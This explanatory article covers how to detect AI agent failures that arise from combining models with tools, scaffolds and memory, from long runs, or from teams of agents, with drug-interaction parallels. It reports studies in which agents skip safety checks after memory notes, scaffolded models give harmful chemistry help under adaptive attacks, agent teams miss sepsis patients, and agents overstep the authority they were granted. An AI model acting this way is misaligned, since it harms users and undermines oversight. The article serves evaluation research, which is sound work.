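# Detecting failures that appear only when AI models are combined with tools or scaffolds

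## What is a combination failure, and why can testing the parts miss it?

An AI model is a trained network that takes in text or images and produces a response. Developers test models before release, often by sending them prompts and grading the replies. Most products, though, put the model inside software that gives it documents, lets it run programs or browse the web, and keeps calling it until the job is done. A combination failure is one that appears in the assembled system but is absent, or much rarer, when testers try the parts separately. Doctors have long had to deal with medicines that are safe alone but dangerous together, and several methods for finding combination failures come from drug safety surveillance, also called pharmacovigilance, which is the collection and analysis of harms from medicines already on sale.

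### The parts of an agent

For example, a company might give its programmers a coding assistant. The assistant's model can only produce text. It runs inside a scaffold (some papers say "harness"), which is the software and prompts that feed the model context, call it repeatedly and carry out its actions. The scaffold offers the model tools, which are anything it can call to read or change the world outside its text. This assistant's tools are a file editor, a code runner and a browser. The scaffold also keeps a memory, a file of notes that the assistant writes in one session and reads in the next.

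When a programmer asks for a bug fix, the scaffold sends the model the request along with standing instructions and any saved notes. The model responds with a request to open a file. The scaffold checks that the permissions allow it, opens the file and returns the contents. The model then requests a browser search for an error message, and the exchange can continue for hundreds of rounds. The run's trajectory is the complete record of its messages, tool calls, results and actions, in order. A configuration is a specific combination of model version, scaffold, tools, permissions, memory and instructions, so adding a browser tool or editing an instruction creates a new configuration even if the model stays the same.

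*Boiling the Frog* (Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues, 2026) treats safety as a property of a model working through a particular scaffold in a particular environment. One reason is that a model without write access cannot ruin a file. Another is that data moves between parts. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (2026) attributes the risk more to combinations of tool calls than to single calls. In a combination, one tool's output goes to the model, which then picks another tool and writes its input. In the coding assistant, a browser that returns one misleading page does limited damage on its own, as does a memory that accurately stores what the assistant has learned. With both switched on, the assistant can save the misleading page to its notes, where it can affect every later session.

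### Combination, duration and pattern of use

A failure that a short test of the model misses may come from combining the model with tools or scaffolds, from the length of the run, or from the pattern of use. The same configuration can work for fifty steps and fail at the four-hundredth, perhaps because small errors have accumulated. Real users may also bring tasks, or sequences of tasks, that no tester tried. To tell these causes apart, an evaluator varies one and holds the other two fixed. To test for duration, for instance, the evaluator keeps the configuration and the kind of task constant and compares failures early and late in the run.

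Real cases often mix them. In *The Memory Trap* (2026), Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues gave coding agents low-stakes chores, such as deleting a stale to-do file. When the agent asked for confirmation, a scripted user told it to stop asking, and the agent saved a note to that effect. The scaffold then loaded the note into a new session, where the agent faced simulated tasks with much higher stakes and a good reason to check before acting. Without notes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 skipped the check in fewer than 1% of episodes. With notes, Sonnet skipped it in 66 to 81% and Opus in 35 to 58%, depending on the set of tasks.

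No one in that experiment attacked the agent or asked it for anything harmful. This was a combination failure because it required both a memory and tools that could take actions, but it also required a memory filled by ordinary requests. An evaluator who tested the agent with its memory enabled but empty would presumably have found nothing wrong.

### Measuring an interaction

The basic quantity is prevalence, the share of conversations, turns or runs in which a given failure occurs. Prevalence can differ greatly depending on which unit is counted. If a failure occurs in 0.1% of turns, and turns are independent, it occurs in about 2% of 20-turn conversations.

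A prevalence means little without a control, the comparison group or period that shows what the failure rate would have been without the change under study. In the memory experiment, the control was the same set of tasks with no notes loaded. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that if the version with memory also gets a different prompt, a larger text budget or extra retries, the difference between the two failure rates no longer isolates the effect of memory. The control should also include a measure of how much ordinary work the agent completed, because an agent that does nothing will have a very low failure rate.

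With two components there are four configurations to compare. Write r00 for the failure rate with neither component, r10 and r01 for the rates with only one of them, and r11 for the rate with both. The interaction is the part of r11 that the separate effects, added together, do not explain:

r11 − r10 − r01 + r00

Epidemiologists use the same formula for diseases with two causes. Kowall, Stang and Rathmann (2025) call it the interaction contrast in *Interaction and Effect Modification in Clinical and Epidemiological Studies*. The table applies it to an invented coding assistant and to real lung cancer figures from VanderWeele and Knol's *A Tutorial on Interaction* (2014).

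| | Coding assistant (browser, memory) | Lung cancer (smoking, asbestos) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.1% | 0.11% |
| Browser alone / smoking alone | 0.2% | 0.95% |
| Memory alone / asbestos alone | 0.2% | 0.67% |
| Both | 1.5% | 4.50% |
| Expected if the effects simply add | 0.3% | 1.51% |
| Interaction | 1.2 percentage points | 2.99 percentage points |

The browser and the memory each add 0.1 percentage points to the assistant's baseline failure rate of 0.1%, so the predicted rate with both is 0.3%. The actual rate is 1.5%, and the remaining 1.2 points are the interaction. Over 100,000 runs, that is 1,500 failures, when the developer would have expected 300 from the separate tests.

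The effects can also be multiplied instead of added. The browser and the memory each double the assistant's baseline failure rate, so a multiplicative forecast would be four times the baseline, or 0.4%. Both scales lead to the same conclusion here, but they can disagree. In the lung cancer data, the joint risk is well above the sum of the effects but below their product (the ratio is 0.78). VanderWeele and Knol show that whenever both factors have some effect, an interaction must exist on at least one of the two scales, so saying only that two things "interact" conveys very little. They recommend reporting both scales, but the additive one matters more for decisions about preventing harm because it measures the number of cases. Removing asbestos lowers a smoker's risk by 3.55 percentage points and a non-smoker's by only 0.56, so smokers' homes should come first, although the risk ratios would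 favor non-smokers' homes. Similarly, turning off the browser prevents 1.3 failures per hundred runs in assistants that have a memory and 0.1 in assistants that do not.

Testing the parts can miss a combination failure because it yields only r00, r10 and r01, and no calculation on those three numbers gives r11. Measuring r11 requires running the fourth configuration.

Removing parts from the finished product, which engineers call ablation, has a different weakness. Removing either the browser or the memory alone from the full assistant lowers the failure rate by 1.3 points, so the two parts together would seem to account for 2.6 points of a rate that is only 1.5. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns that an ablation result is specific to the configuration in which the part was removed. Ablation can also fail to identify a responsible part. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*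 (2026) found that complete scaffolds made models much less safe, but disabling the tools or the memory alone changed little.

A full factorial design, which tests every combination, avoids both problems. *Understanding Tool-Augmented Agents for Lean Formalization* (2026) used one to study the capability of an agent that translates mathematics into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The agent had three aids: a translation model, feedback from the Lean compiler, and search. Turning each one on or off gives eight configurations. Ten aids would give 1,024, which is why few developers test them all.

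### Strict and graded cases

In the strict case, the failure happens only with the combination, so r00, r10 and r01 are all zero and r11 is not. Kowall and colleagues give the example of phenylketonuria, an inherited disease that requires both a genetic predisposition and a diet containing the amino acid phenylalanine. Some agent failures are necessarily strict. For example, an assistant can delete a database because of a bad note only if it has both the note and a tool that can reach the database.

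The graded case, in which each part carries some risk alone and the pair carries far more, is harder to spot because the failure already looks familiar. The invented assistant is a graded case, since it fails in 0.1% of runs with neither component. Even so, most of its failures with the pair need both components. If the same tasks and random draws are used in every configuration, 1.5% of runs fail with both components. At most 0.2% of runs could also have failed with the browser alone, and at most another 0.2% with the memory alone. That leaves at least 1.1% of all runs that fail with the pair but would not have failed with either part alone.

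### What a clean test record can rule out

Strictness is difficult to establish by testing, because seeing no failures doesn't show that the failure rate is zero. If the true failure rate is p, then n independent trials all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, which is the upper 95% confidence limit on the rate after n trials without a failure. This is called the "rule of three". *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule, for n above 30, to surgeons who were reporting series of operations with no deaths. The approximation is very close. For 13,000 trials without a failure, *The First Positive* (2022) gives the exact numerator as 2.9954.

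After 3,000 trials without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 0.1%, so testers can't safely rule out one failure in a thousand runs. A system with that failure rate would pass all 3,000 trials about one time in twenty, and at a million runs a day it would fail about a thousand times a day.

Test suites for agents are often much smaller than that, since each trial may take many minutes of computing. Suppose the developer of the hypothetical assistant runs 300 trials per configuration. The browser-only version has a better than even chance of passing all 300, and so does the memory-only version. The version with both components would fail four or five times on average and has only about a 1% chance of passing them all. Here, a modest test of the combined version is more useful than a large test of the versions with one component. Measuring the size of the interaction takes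 more trials. With 300 in each of the four configurations, the 95% margin of error is about 1.6 percentage points, which is larger than the interaction itself. With 3,000 in each, it shrinks to about 0.5.

The rule also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Three thousand light rewordings of fifty tasks contain much less information than three thousand different tasks. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US standards agency NIST, notes that controlled tests before release cannot reproduce the variety of interactions in real use.

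### How drug trials miss interactions: the case of terfenadine

The same arithmetic applies to drug trials. In the mid-1990s a new drug typically reached the US market after 3,000 to 4,000 people had taken it, few of them for longer than a year. Trials exclude many old, very young and seriously ill people, and they test combinations of drugs least of all. If 2% of 3,000 participants take a particular second medicine, only 60 people have tried the pair, and seeing no harm among them leaves an upper limit of 5% on the rate of harm. Some harms are therefore discovered only after a drug is on sale. Of 548 new drugs that the United States approved from 1975 through 1999, 45 later acquired the most severe kind of warning label and 16 left the market, according to a summary in NEJM Clinician (2002). The parallel with AI is imperfect, partly because an engineer can rerun an agent a thousand times,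 which a doctor can't do with a patient.

Terfenadine, sold as Seldane, was one of the drugs that left the market. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it in 1985 for seasonal allergies, and it was the first antihistamine sold in the US that caused no more drowsiness than a placebo. FDA's *Terfenadine; Proposal To Withdraw Approval of Two New Drug Applications* (1997) describes how other medicines can make it dangerous. An enzyme called CYP3A4 normally converts almost all of the swallowed terfenadine into fexofenadine, which relieves the allergy, so very little of the original drug circulates in the blood. Certain medicines, including the antifungal ketoconazole and the antibiotic erythromycin, block the enzyme. Terfenadine then builds up and interferes with potassium channels in the heart, which delays the heart's electrical recovery after each beat. That delay can set off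 torsades de pointes, an abnormal and sometimes fatal heart rhythm, even in patients taking the recommended dose.

Tests of terfenadine alone were unlikely to reveal the danger. The review *Beyond Body Weight* explains that animals and people both break the drug down efficiently when they take nothing else. Developers at the time also did not routinely screen new drugs for this effect on the heart.

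*QTc prolongation assessment in anticancer drug development* places the first recognised case at the National Naval Medical Center in Bethesda, Maryland, in the autumn of 1989, more than four years after terfenadine was approved. According to FDA's summary of the published case, a 39-year-old woman taking prescribed terfenadine had also treated herself with ketoconazole, and she arrived after two days of fainting spells. In drug safety, a report like hers is called a signal, which is evidence that a harm may be more common than expected. A signal is strong enough to investigate but does not prove a cause, and proving this one took laboratory work on the enzyme and the heart channels.

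The manufacturer wrote to doctors in August 1990, and in July 1992 it sent 600,000 messages with a boxed warning against the combinations. FDA (1992) said that only a very small number of the patients with serious rhythm disturbances had no identifiable risk factor, which comes close to the strict case.

Warnings reduced the dangerous prescriptions but did not end them. Pharmacists' screening software missed some. Patients kept leftover allergy pills from one season to the next, and might take them during a course of antibiotics from a different doctor. The list of medicines known to block the enzyme kept growing. FDA concluded that even perfect prescribing could not remove all the risk. Its position changed when fexofenadine was approved as a drug in its own right in July 1996, because fexofenadine gave patients essentially all the benefit without the effect on the heart. In January 1997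 the agency proposed to withdraw terfenadine. According to FDA, the maker of Seldane planned to stop distributing it as of 1 February 1998, nearly thirteen years after terfenadine was approved.

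## Do a model's safety results hold once it is put inside a scaffold?

Most published safety scores for AI models come from testing the model alone. Several research groups have compared the same models with and without a scaffold. The scores barely changed in many configurations, but in others they changed by tens of percentage points. Some of the apparent loss of safety comes from the test rather than the model.

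The control in these comparisons is the bare-model baseline, which is the failure rate of the same model version on the same requests, under the same scoring rules, without a scaffold. In *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, for example, a drug-discovery agent called DrugAgent gave harmful help under attack on 58% of requests when it ran on GPT-5.2 and on 38% when it ran on GPT-5.5. Without the scaffold, GPT-5.2 failed on 56% of those requests and GPT-5.5 on 2%. The scaffold therefore raised the failure rate by 2 percentage points for GPT-5.2 and by 36 for GPT-5.5, even though the agent failed more often with GPT-5.2.

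### A large test with small average effects

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six leading models on 2,617 items in four configurations and analyzed 60,112 scored answers. The items came from four benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). BBQ tests for social bias, and TruthfulQA tests for common misconceptions. A sycophancy set tests whether the model just agrees with the user's stated opinion. The last benchmark, a mix of XSTest and OR-Bench, tests whether a model refuses harmful requests without refusing harmless ones that sound alarming. Gringras registered the hypotheses and the main analysis before collecting data, which makes accidental findings less likely in a study with so many models, tests and scoring choices.

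In the baseline configuration the model received the question and answered it. The other three configurations used common scaffold designs:

- **ReAct** has the model write down its reasoning before each tool call, for up to five rounds.
- **The critic scaffold** has a second copy of the model check the first copy's answer for unsafe, biased, sycophantic or false content. The first copy may then revise the answer once.
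- **Map-reduce** has the model split the task into sub-questions. Separate calls to the model, known as workers, each answer one sub-question, and a final call combines their answers.

| Configuration | Safe answers | Change in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Bare model | 75.9% | |
| ReAct | 75.1% | −0.8 (−1.2 to −0.2) |
| Critic | 75.0% | −0.8 (−1.5 to −0.2) |
| Map-reduce | 68.6% | −7.3 (−8.1 to −6.4) |

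Before seeing the data, Gringras set 2 points as the smallest difference that could plausibly affect a decision to deploy a model. The intervals for ReAct and the critic lie entirely inside that margin, which is good evidence that their average effect is small. Map-reduce is well outside that margin, with roughly one additional unsafe answer for every 14 questions.

The ReAct result is weak evidence about agents with powerful tools. The ReAct scaffold tested had a calculator, a scratchpad and a text search limited to the prompt, but no browser, no memory and no way to change a file. The model called a tool in about a quarter of its runs. Gringras built the test software mainly with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the six models tested. Excluding that model from the results reduces the map-reduce effect from 7.3 points to 5.6.

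### When the scaffold changes the question

Much of the apparent loss of safety under map-reduce seems to come from how the scaffold changed the questions. Three of the four benchmarks are multiple choice. A BBQ item, for example, may describe two people, ask which of them did something bad, and offer both names along with an option such as "not answerable", which is the safe answer if the passage doesn't settle the question. When map-reduce split such an item into sub-questions, the answer options usually disappeared. Gringras traced 150 runs. In 75 of them, the input to the splitting step contained answer options, but only 8 of the 423 worker calls that followed contained any. The workers answered an open question, and the final call, which did include the options, had to turn their answers into a choice.

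To test this explanation, Gringras reran 200 BBQ and TruthfulQA items on five models, with the options added back to every worker's prompt. Out of 1,000 answers per configuration, the models gave 854 safe answers without a scaffold, 681 with ordinary map-reduce, and 784 with map-reduce and the options restored. Restoring the options recovered about 60% of the loss overall, but 91% for Claude Opus 4.6 and none for Llama 4. The new prompts also told workers to consider the options, so that instruction may have contributed to the recovery.

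A smaller comparison also suggests that two scaffolds with the same name can behave very differently. The popular software library LangChain offers a map-reduce design in which each worker also sees the original question. On 50 BBQ items with the model DeepSeek V3.2, this design scored 4 points below its comparison condition, while Gringras's own map-reduce lost 28 points.

Whether the loss is real depends on the use. Anyone who sends multiple-choice questions through this scaffold will get worse answers. An ordinary open question has no answer options to lose, so the 7.3-point drop is a poor forecast for people who ask one. Question format can change a safety score even without a scaffold that splits up the question. Gringras gave five models 220 questions in both multiple-choice and open-ended form. The share of non-sycophantic answers was 33.7% in one format and 53.3% in the other. For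 BBQ, the shares of safe answers were 94.3% and 99.2%. Some of the difference may come from the scoring, because a program read the multiple-choice answers while an AI judge graded the open-ended ones.

Scoring errors can also look like scaffold effects. While testing commercial agent frameworks, Gringras found a 48-point gap between two of them on a factual quiz. The scoring program looked for a single capital letter, so when an answer began "I can determine that", it recorded the pronoun "I" as the model's choice. Fixing this cut the gap to 15 points. In another test, the models never chose "unknown" on BBQ, which looked like a dramatic increase in bias, but the program had left the answer options out of the prompt. Gringras caught both errors by reading the models' exact inputs and outputs. The planned statistical checks would not have caught the first.

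Judging refusals by keywords was just as unreliable. In an exploratory analysis of how often a scaffold's sub-tasks leaked information, the rate was 39.3% when scored by a keyword program and 4.4% when scored by an AI judge. Relying on the keyword program would have created, reversed or overstated four of the study's five exploratory findings. A scaffold changes the length and style of a model's answers, so a scoring rule that worked on the bare model needs to be checked again.

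### What the averages hid

On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce moved Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 in opposite directions. Claude Opus 4.6's share of independent answers fell 16.8 points, from 49.0% to 32.2%, while Llama 4's rose 18.8 points, from 11.0% to 29.8%. The pooled share barely changed, from 33.8% to 34.2%, so a developer who relied on it would have misjudged the effect on either model.

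Gringras offers a tentative explanation. Each sycophancy question comes with a description of the user, which may include political views. When the model splits up the question, it can leave those views out or copy them into the sub-questions. Claude Opus 4.6 copied such details in about half of its runs, and Llama 4 in about a quarter. When Opus copied them, it gave an independent answer 18.7% of the time, compared with 46.0% when it didn't. This is a correlation and may not be causal, because the questions where copying happened may have been harder.

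The effects also differed between benchmarks. Map-reduce lowered TruthfulQA scores by 19.3 points but raised scores on the refusal benchmark by 8.4 points. The improvement in refusals was mixed, since GPT-5.2 refused far fewer harmless requests, but Llama 4's refusal rate on unsafe requests fell from 94.4% to 83.2%.

The critic scaffold's pooled change was only −0.8 points, but accuracy fell from 84.9% to 67.9% on BBQ items where the passage contains the answer. On items where it doesn't, accuracy rose from 96.8% to 98.6%. The loss of answer options can't explain the drop, because this scaffold kept them. The cause may be the critic's instructions. In a follow-up, Gringras kept the number of model calls at four and varied only how forcefully the prompts warned about bias. The mildest wording changed BBQ accuracy by less than 4 points in every model. The most forceful wording lowered it in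 all six models, by 2.3 to 22.0 points, mostly because they answered "unknown" when the passage gave the answer. Editing one of a scaffold's prompts can therefore affect results as much as changing its structure.

### Science agents and harmful requests

The agents in *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* are closer to real products than Gringras's deliberately simple scaffolds. The study tested five published scaffolds for chemistry and biomedical research, each with four OpenAI models, on 50 harmful chemistry requests. It tried each request three times and counted a failure if AI judges found harmful help in any reply. It also ran an automated attack that adapts to the model's earlier replies. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of requests that got harmful help when the researchers simply asked, followed by the percentage under the adaptive attack.

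| | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6-Luna | GPT-6-Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare model | 2 / 56 | 4 / 2 | 10 / 10 | 4 / 2 |
| CACTUS | 4 / 36 | 8 / 60 | 14 / 66 | 2 / 24 |
| ChemToolAgent | 20 / 76 | 8 / 60 | 10 / 42 | 4 / 26 |
| Biomni | 24 / 76 | 14 / 56 | 8 / 50 | 4 / 28 |
| STELLA | 2 / 62 | 4 / 54 | 8 / 50 | 2 / 30 |
| DrugAgent | 72 / 58 | 50 / 38 | 28 / 28 | 4 / 8 |

GPT-5.2 complied with 2% of direct requests on its own, 20% in ChemToolAgent, 24% in Biomni and 72% in DrugAgent. STELLA did not raise the rate. Compliance rose much less with GPT-6-Luna, the newest of the four models. No agent raised its rate on direct requests. Under attack, its rate rose from 2% to between 8% and 30%, while GPT-5.5's rose from 2% to between 38% and 60%.

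The largest of these differences are too big to be chance, but their exact size is uncertain. One failure in 50 requests is consistent with a true rate anywhere from almost zero to about 11%, and ten failures with a rate from 10% to 34%. A single request changes the measured rate by 2 points. The figures are also higher because they count the worst of three replies. A single reply from DrugAgent with GPT-5.2 was still harmful 50% of the time on average, compared with 1.3% for the bare model.

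The bare model's 2% under the adaptive attack may also be too low. The researchers ran that attack only once per system because of its cost, and two simpler kinds of adversarial prompt worked on bare GPT-5.5 for 20% and 26% of requests. If the single run against the bare model was unusually unsuccessful, the scaffolds weakened safety less than the table suggests.

Nobody yet knows which part of these scaffolds makes models more willing to give harmful help. Switching off tools or memory changed the attack success rate by at most 6 points. The remaining candidates are the instructions, the added context, the repeated model calls and the way the scaffold connects them, and no experiment has separated their effects. Changes in general scientific ability don't explain the pattern either. On a set of difficult science questions, ChemToolAgent raised GPT-5.2's score from 62% to 68% and DrugAgent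 lowered it to 28%, yet both made the model more willing to give harmful help.

A fall in refusals does not reliably mean a rise in harmful replies. GPT-6-Luna explicitly refused 46% of the direct requests on its own and only 8.7% inside DrugAgent, yet its average share of harmful replies also fell, from 2.7% to 1.3%.

Agents take actions as well as producing text. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) found that a model that refuses a request in chat will often act on it when it has tools. The study counted only requests that the model had refused in chat, so its existing failures could not inflate the result. The drawback is that this baseline can't show cases where tools make a model safer.

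*Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) argues that refusal scores are the wrong measure for agents because the harm lies in actions that exceed the authority the user has granted. The same command to delete a folder may be what one user wants and a disaster for another. A bare model can't act, so its rate of such failures is always zero, which makes it a poor baseline. Comparing two configurations that can both act but have different permissions or instructions is more informative.

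### Teams of agents

A scaffold can also run several copies of a model as a team, and then the natural baseline is one agent doing the whole job. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single programming agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers. All nine used the same Claude model. One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions set targets of catching at least 95% of cases and keeping the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient.

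The two targets can't both be met. The test set has 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis. Treatment costs $4,000 and discharge $500, so catching 27 cases costs an average of at least $1,445 per patient. The agents had to choose which target to miss, and teams missed more sepsis cases than single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the team's program caught 59 percentage points fewer of the sepsis cases than the single agent's, or about 16 or 17 more missed patients out of 28. The gap was 36 points with Claude Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only about 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6.

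A team's result on one task did not predict its result on another, so the first task doesn't show that stronger models make worse teams in general. In a second task, the agents built a news recommender that had to trade off audience size against misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points, while the other four lost between 12 and 17.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem for someone else. Each programmer agent on a team had one module to write. Teams were less likely than single agents to run the assembled program on real data, to notice that it was missing sick patients, and to fix the problem if they noticed it. Across all models, the single agent's program scored 24.1 points higher than the team's, but the difference shrank to 3.9 points after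 the researchers adjusted for those three behaviors.

That calculation is suggestive, but the behaviors were not assigned at random, and the AI model that labeled them had access to each run's outcome. The experiments with different team structures are stronger evidence. Giving one programmer authority over the safety of the whole system, and having the manager write a safety specification first, brought the sepsis teams back to the level of single agents. Adding a group chat or having agents review each other's work did not reliably do so, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. For the recommender, diffusion of responsibility consistently explained part of the gap in only one model. The study tested only Claude models, so other families may behave differently.

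Agents can also interfere with each other when each one works for a different person. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested 77 scenarios in which several users share a limited resource, such as a computing budget or a clinic's calendar. It compared a single agent serving everyone with separate agents, one per user, that could message each other. With Claude Opus 5, the single agent achieved 64% of the best possible result on the computing budget, and the separate agents achieved 30%. In the clinic, the single agent booked the urgent patient on time and rebooked the displaced patient in about 84% of cases, compared with about 70% for separate agents.

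Letting agents message each other improved results in one setting but worsened them in another. In the computing budget task, separate Opus 5 agents reached 7% of the optimum without messages and 30% with them. In the clinic, where agents could also read shared patient notes, the success rate was 81.0% without messages and 69.5% with them.

In scenarios where personal assistants arranged a group order or booking, the cause was easier to find. One user made a specific request, and in at least 94% of completed runs someone sent it to the agent that placed the order. But in only 47% to 67% of those runs, depending on the model, did the message reach that agent's context before it placed the order. When the purchase was blocked until the agent had read its messages, 73.1% of the Opus 5 runs that had failed now succeeded. But 45.5% also succeeded when rerun without any change, so the block accounts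 for only part of the improvement.

Most of these scenarios measure how well a group is served, not safety in the usual sense. Nine of the assistant scenarios did involve safety, such as one in which a user must eat early because of a medication schedule. In those nine, too, the single agent honored the request more often.

### Can small averages and large effects both be right?

One study reports an average effect of less than one point and another reports an increase of 70 points, but much of the conflict disappears when both are summarized in the same way. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* tested five agents with four models each. Across the 20 pairings, harmful compliance with direct requests rose by an average of 9.5 points, or 3.5 without DrugAgent. The median change was only 1 point, because most pairings changed little and a few changed a lot. The study by Gringras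 found a small average effect, but it also contains large individual differences. On TruthfulQA, DeepSeek V3.2's safety score differed by 47.5 points between its best and worst configurations.

Gringras also reports that the choice of scaffold explains just 0.5% of the variance in outcomes, while the choice of benchmark explains 15.1%. The small figure sounds reassuring, but it is a poor guide to harm. Every answer is either safe or unsafe, so most of the variance comes from differences between individual answers. Suppose that half of all answers come from a bare model that is safe 75.9% of the time, and half from a scaffold that is safe 68.6% of the time. The share of variance that the scaffold explains is then

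(0.073 / 2)² / (0.7225 × 0.2775) ≈ 0.7%

where 0.073 is the difference between the two rates and 0.7225 is their average. A scaffold can explain less than 1% of the variance and still cause an extra unsafe answer in every 14.

Under adaptive attack, however, the rate rose in 19 of the 20 pairings, and the average increase across all 20 was about 29 points. That increase is large by any summary. None of the benchmarks Gringras used had an attacker that adapted to the model's replies. The starting points also differed. A model that fails on 2% of requests can improve by at most 2 points but can get much worse, whereas a sycophancy score of 34% can move a long way in either direction.

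The science agents also had more substantial tools and instructions than Gringras's scaffolds. Evidence on ordinary ability suggests that realistic scaffolds can matter a lot. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) gave five models research and reasoning tasks under three scaffolds. Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy on the harder tasks varied by 28 points depending on the scaffold. That figure excludes runs spoiled by a software fault, and including them reduces it to 14 points. One of the scaffolds also had different browsing tools. Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on their scaffold, but the data did not support this. According to *Beyond the Leaderboard*, a review of 27 papers by Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais (2026), more scaffolding is not reliably better.

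An average over many scaffolds can show whether scaffolds tend to make models less safe, but it is almost no help in deciding whether to release a single configuration, which is what a developer usually ships. Gringras estimated how well a single overall safety score would hold up if the scaffolds and benchmarks changed, on a scale from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). The estimate was 0.25, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.88, which is too wide to support a release decision. It is safer to repeat the safety tests on both the configuration that will ship and the bare model, and again whenever the model, the instructions or the tools change.

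## Which failures appear only over long runs or repeated use?

An agent that passes short tests may still fail late in a long run, for either of two reasons. The risk of failure may be the same at every step, so a longer run gives the agent more chances to fail. Many short tests can measure this kind of risk. Alternatively, the risk may rise during the run because something earlier changed how the model behaves, which only long tests can reveal.

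### The arithmetic of repeated chances

As with repeated test trials, if each of n steps independently fails with probability p, the chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each step independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failure, a 50-step test fails 0.5% of the time and a 5,000-step run fails 39% of the time. Half of all runs would fail by about step 6,900. Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) proposes a model of this kind for ordinary task failures. In that model, an agent's half-life is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a human would need. An agent with a three-hour half-life would complete about 80% of its one-hour tasks.

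The formula also covers repeated use, with runs in place of steps. If one run in 10,000 fails and a company starts 5,000 runs a day, it will see at least one failure on 39% of days. Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, use the same calculation for large groups of agents. They warn that shared prompts and model versions can make failures cluster, so several may occur at once after a long quiet period.

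Runs also end, which limits the exposure. Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, treats each attempt as a race between finishing the job, stopping safely and acting outside the approved limits. If the chances of these are s, g and e, and they stay constant, the probability that the run eventually ends in a failure is

e / (s + g + e)

Suppose each attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance (e) of ending the run in failure and a 1 in 1,000 chance of finishing the task, and the agent never gives up. About 9% of its runs will end in failure. Adding a 1 in 1,000 chance per attempt of stopping to ask for help cuts that to under 5%. A persistent agent can therefore be more dangerous than one that gives up easily, even if both have the same risk per attempt. Of the 22 incident reports that Bouke audited, 13 involved agents that carried on instead of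 stopping.

### Telling constant risk from rising risk

To tell the two apart, an evaluator divides each run into stretches and calculates the failure rate in each stretch among the runs that had not failed before it. Statisticians call this the hazard rate. The table shows two invented agents, each starting 10,000 runs of 5,000 steps.

| Steps | Agent A: failures | Agent A: failures per 10,000 steps | Agent B: failures | Agent B: failures per 10,000 steps |
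|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–1,000 | 952 | 1.0 | 198 | 0.2 |
| 1,001–2,000 | 861 | 1.0 | 571 | 0.6 |
| 2,001–3,000 | 779 | 1.0 | 878 | 1.0 |
| 3,001–4,000 | 705 | 1.0 | 1,092 | 1.4 |
| 4,001–5,000 | 638 | 1.0 | 1,196 | 1.8 |
| Total | 3,935 | | 3,935 | |

Both agents fail in 39% of runs, so the overall failure rate can't distinguish them. Raw failure counts can mislead too, because agent A's counts fall only as fewer runs remain. The hazard rate, which is the failure rate among runs still going, stays flat for agent A and rises ninefold for agent B. Agent B would fail 0.1% of 50-step tests. A developer who extrapolated from that result and assumed constant risk would predict failures in just under 10% of full runs, about a quarter of the true figure.

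A run that finishes or reaches the step limit leaves the calculation at that point, and the steps it never took count as neither passes nor failures. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026), for example, recorded the step at which each agent first made a claim that ended the episode, treated agents that reached step 20 without one as incomplete observations, and estimated a separate baseline risk for every step. Few published tests allow this calculation. None of the 102 safety evaluations that Bouke examined reported everything it needs, and 79 did not separate running out of budget from failing.

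Pooling easy and hard tasks can also make the hazard rate misleading. Runs of the hard tasks fail early, so the surviving runs are mostly of easy tasks, and the pooled hazard rate falls even if every task has a constant risk. Pooling can hide a rising risk in the same way. In February 2026 Ord dropped the constant-risk model and concluded that agents' risk of failure declines as a task goes on. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, showed that the plots of success against task length used to support such conclusions can't establish that risk declines within a task.

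Zhao's solution is to run each task more than once. If the risk of failure stays constant over time, two runs of a one-hour task are as likely to both succeed as one run of a two-hour version, because the agent works for two hours in total either way. If the risk rises, the two short runs are more likely to succeed because neither reaches the riskier second hour. Zhao applied this to data from METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI agents can complete. In the older of two datasets, all five of the strongest models showed the rising pattern when the paired runs came from different batches. In the newer one, three of five did, but none of ten did in an analysis limited to tasks that people had been timed on. The pattern could also arise if tasks that take people longer are disproportionately hard for AI. Zhao concludes that the same task must be tested at several lengths to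 settle the question.

### Instructions lost along the way

Compaction is a well-documented cause of rising risk. A model works only from the text that the scaffold puts in its context, which has limited room. When a long run fills the context, most scaffolds ask a model to summarise the work so far, discard the original text and continue from the summary. The summary may leave out rules the model was given.

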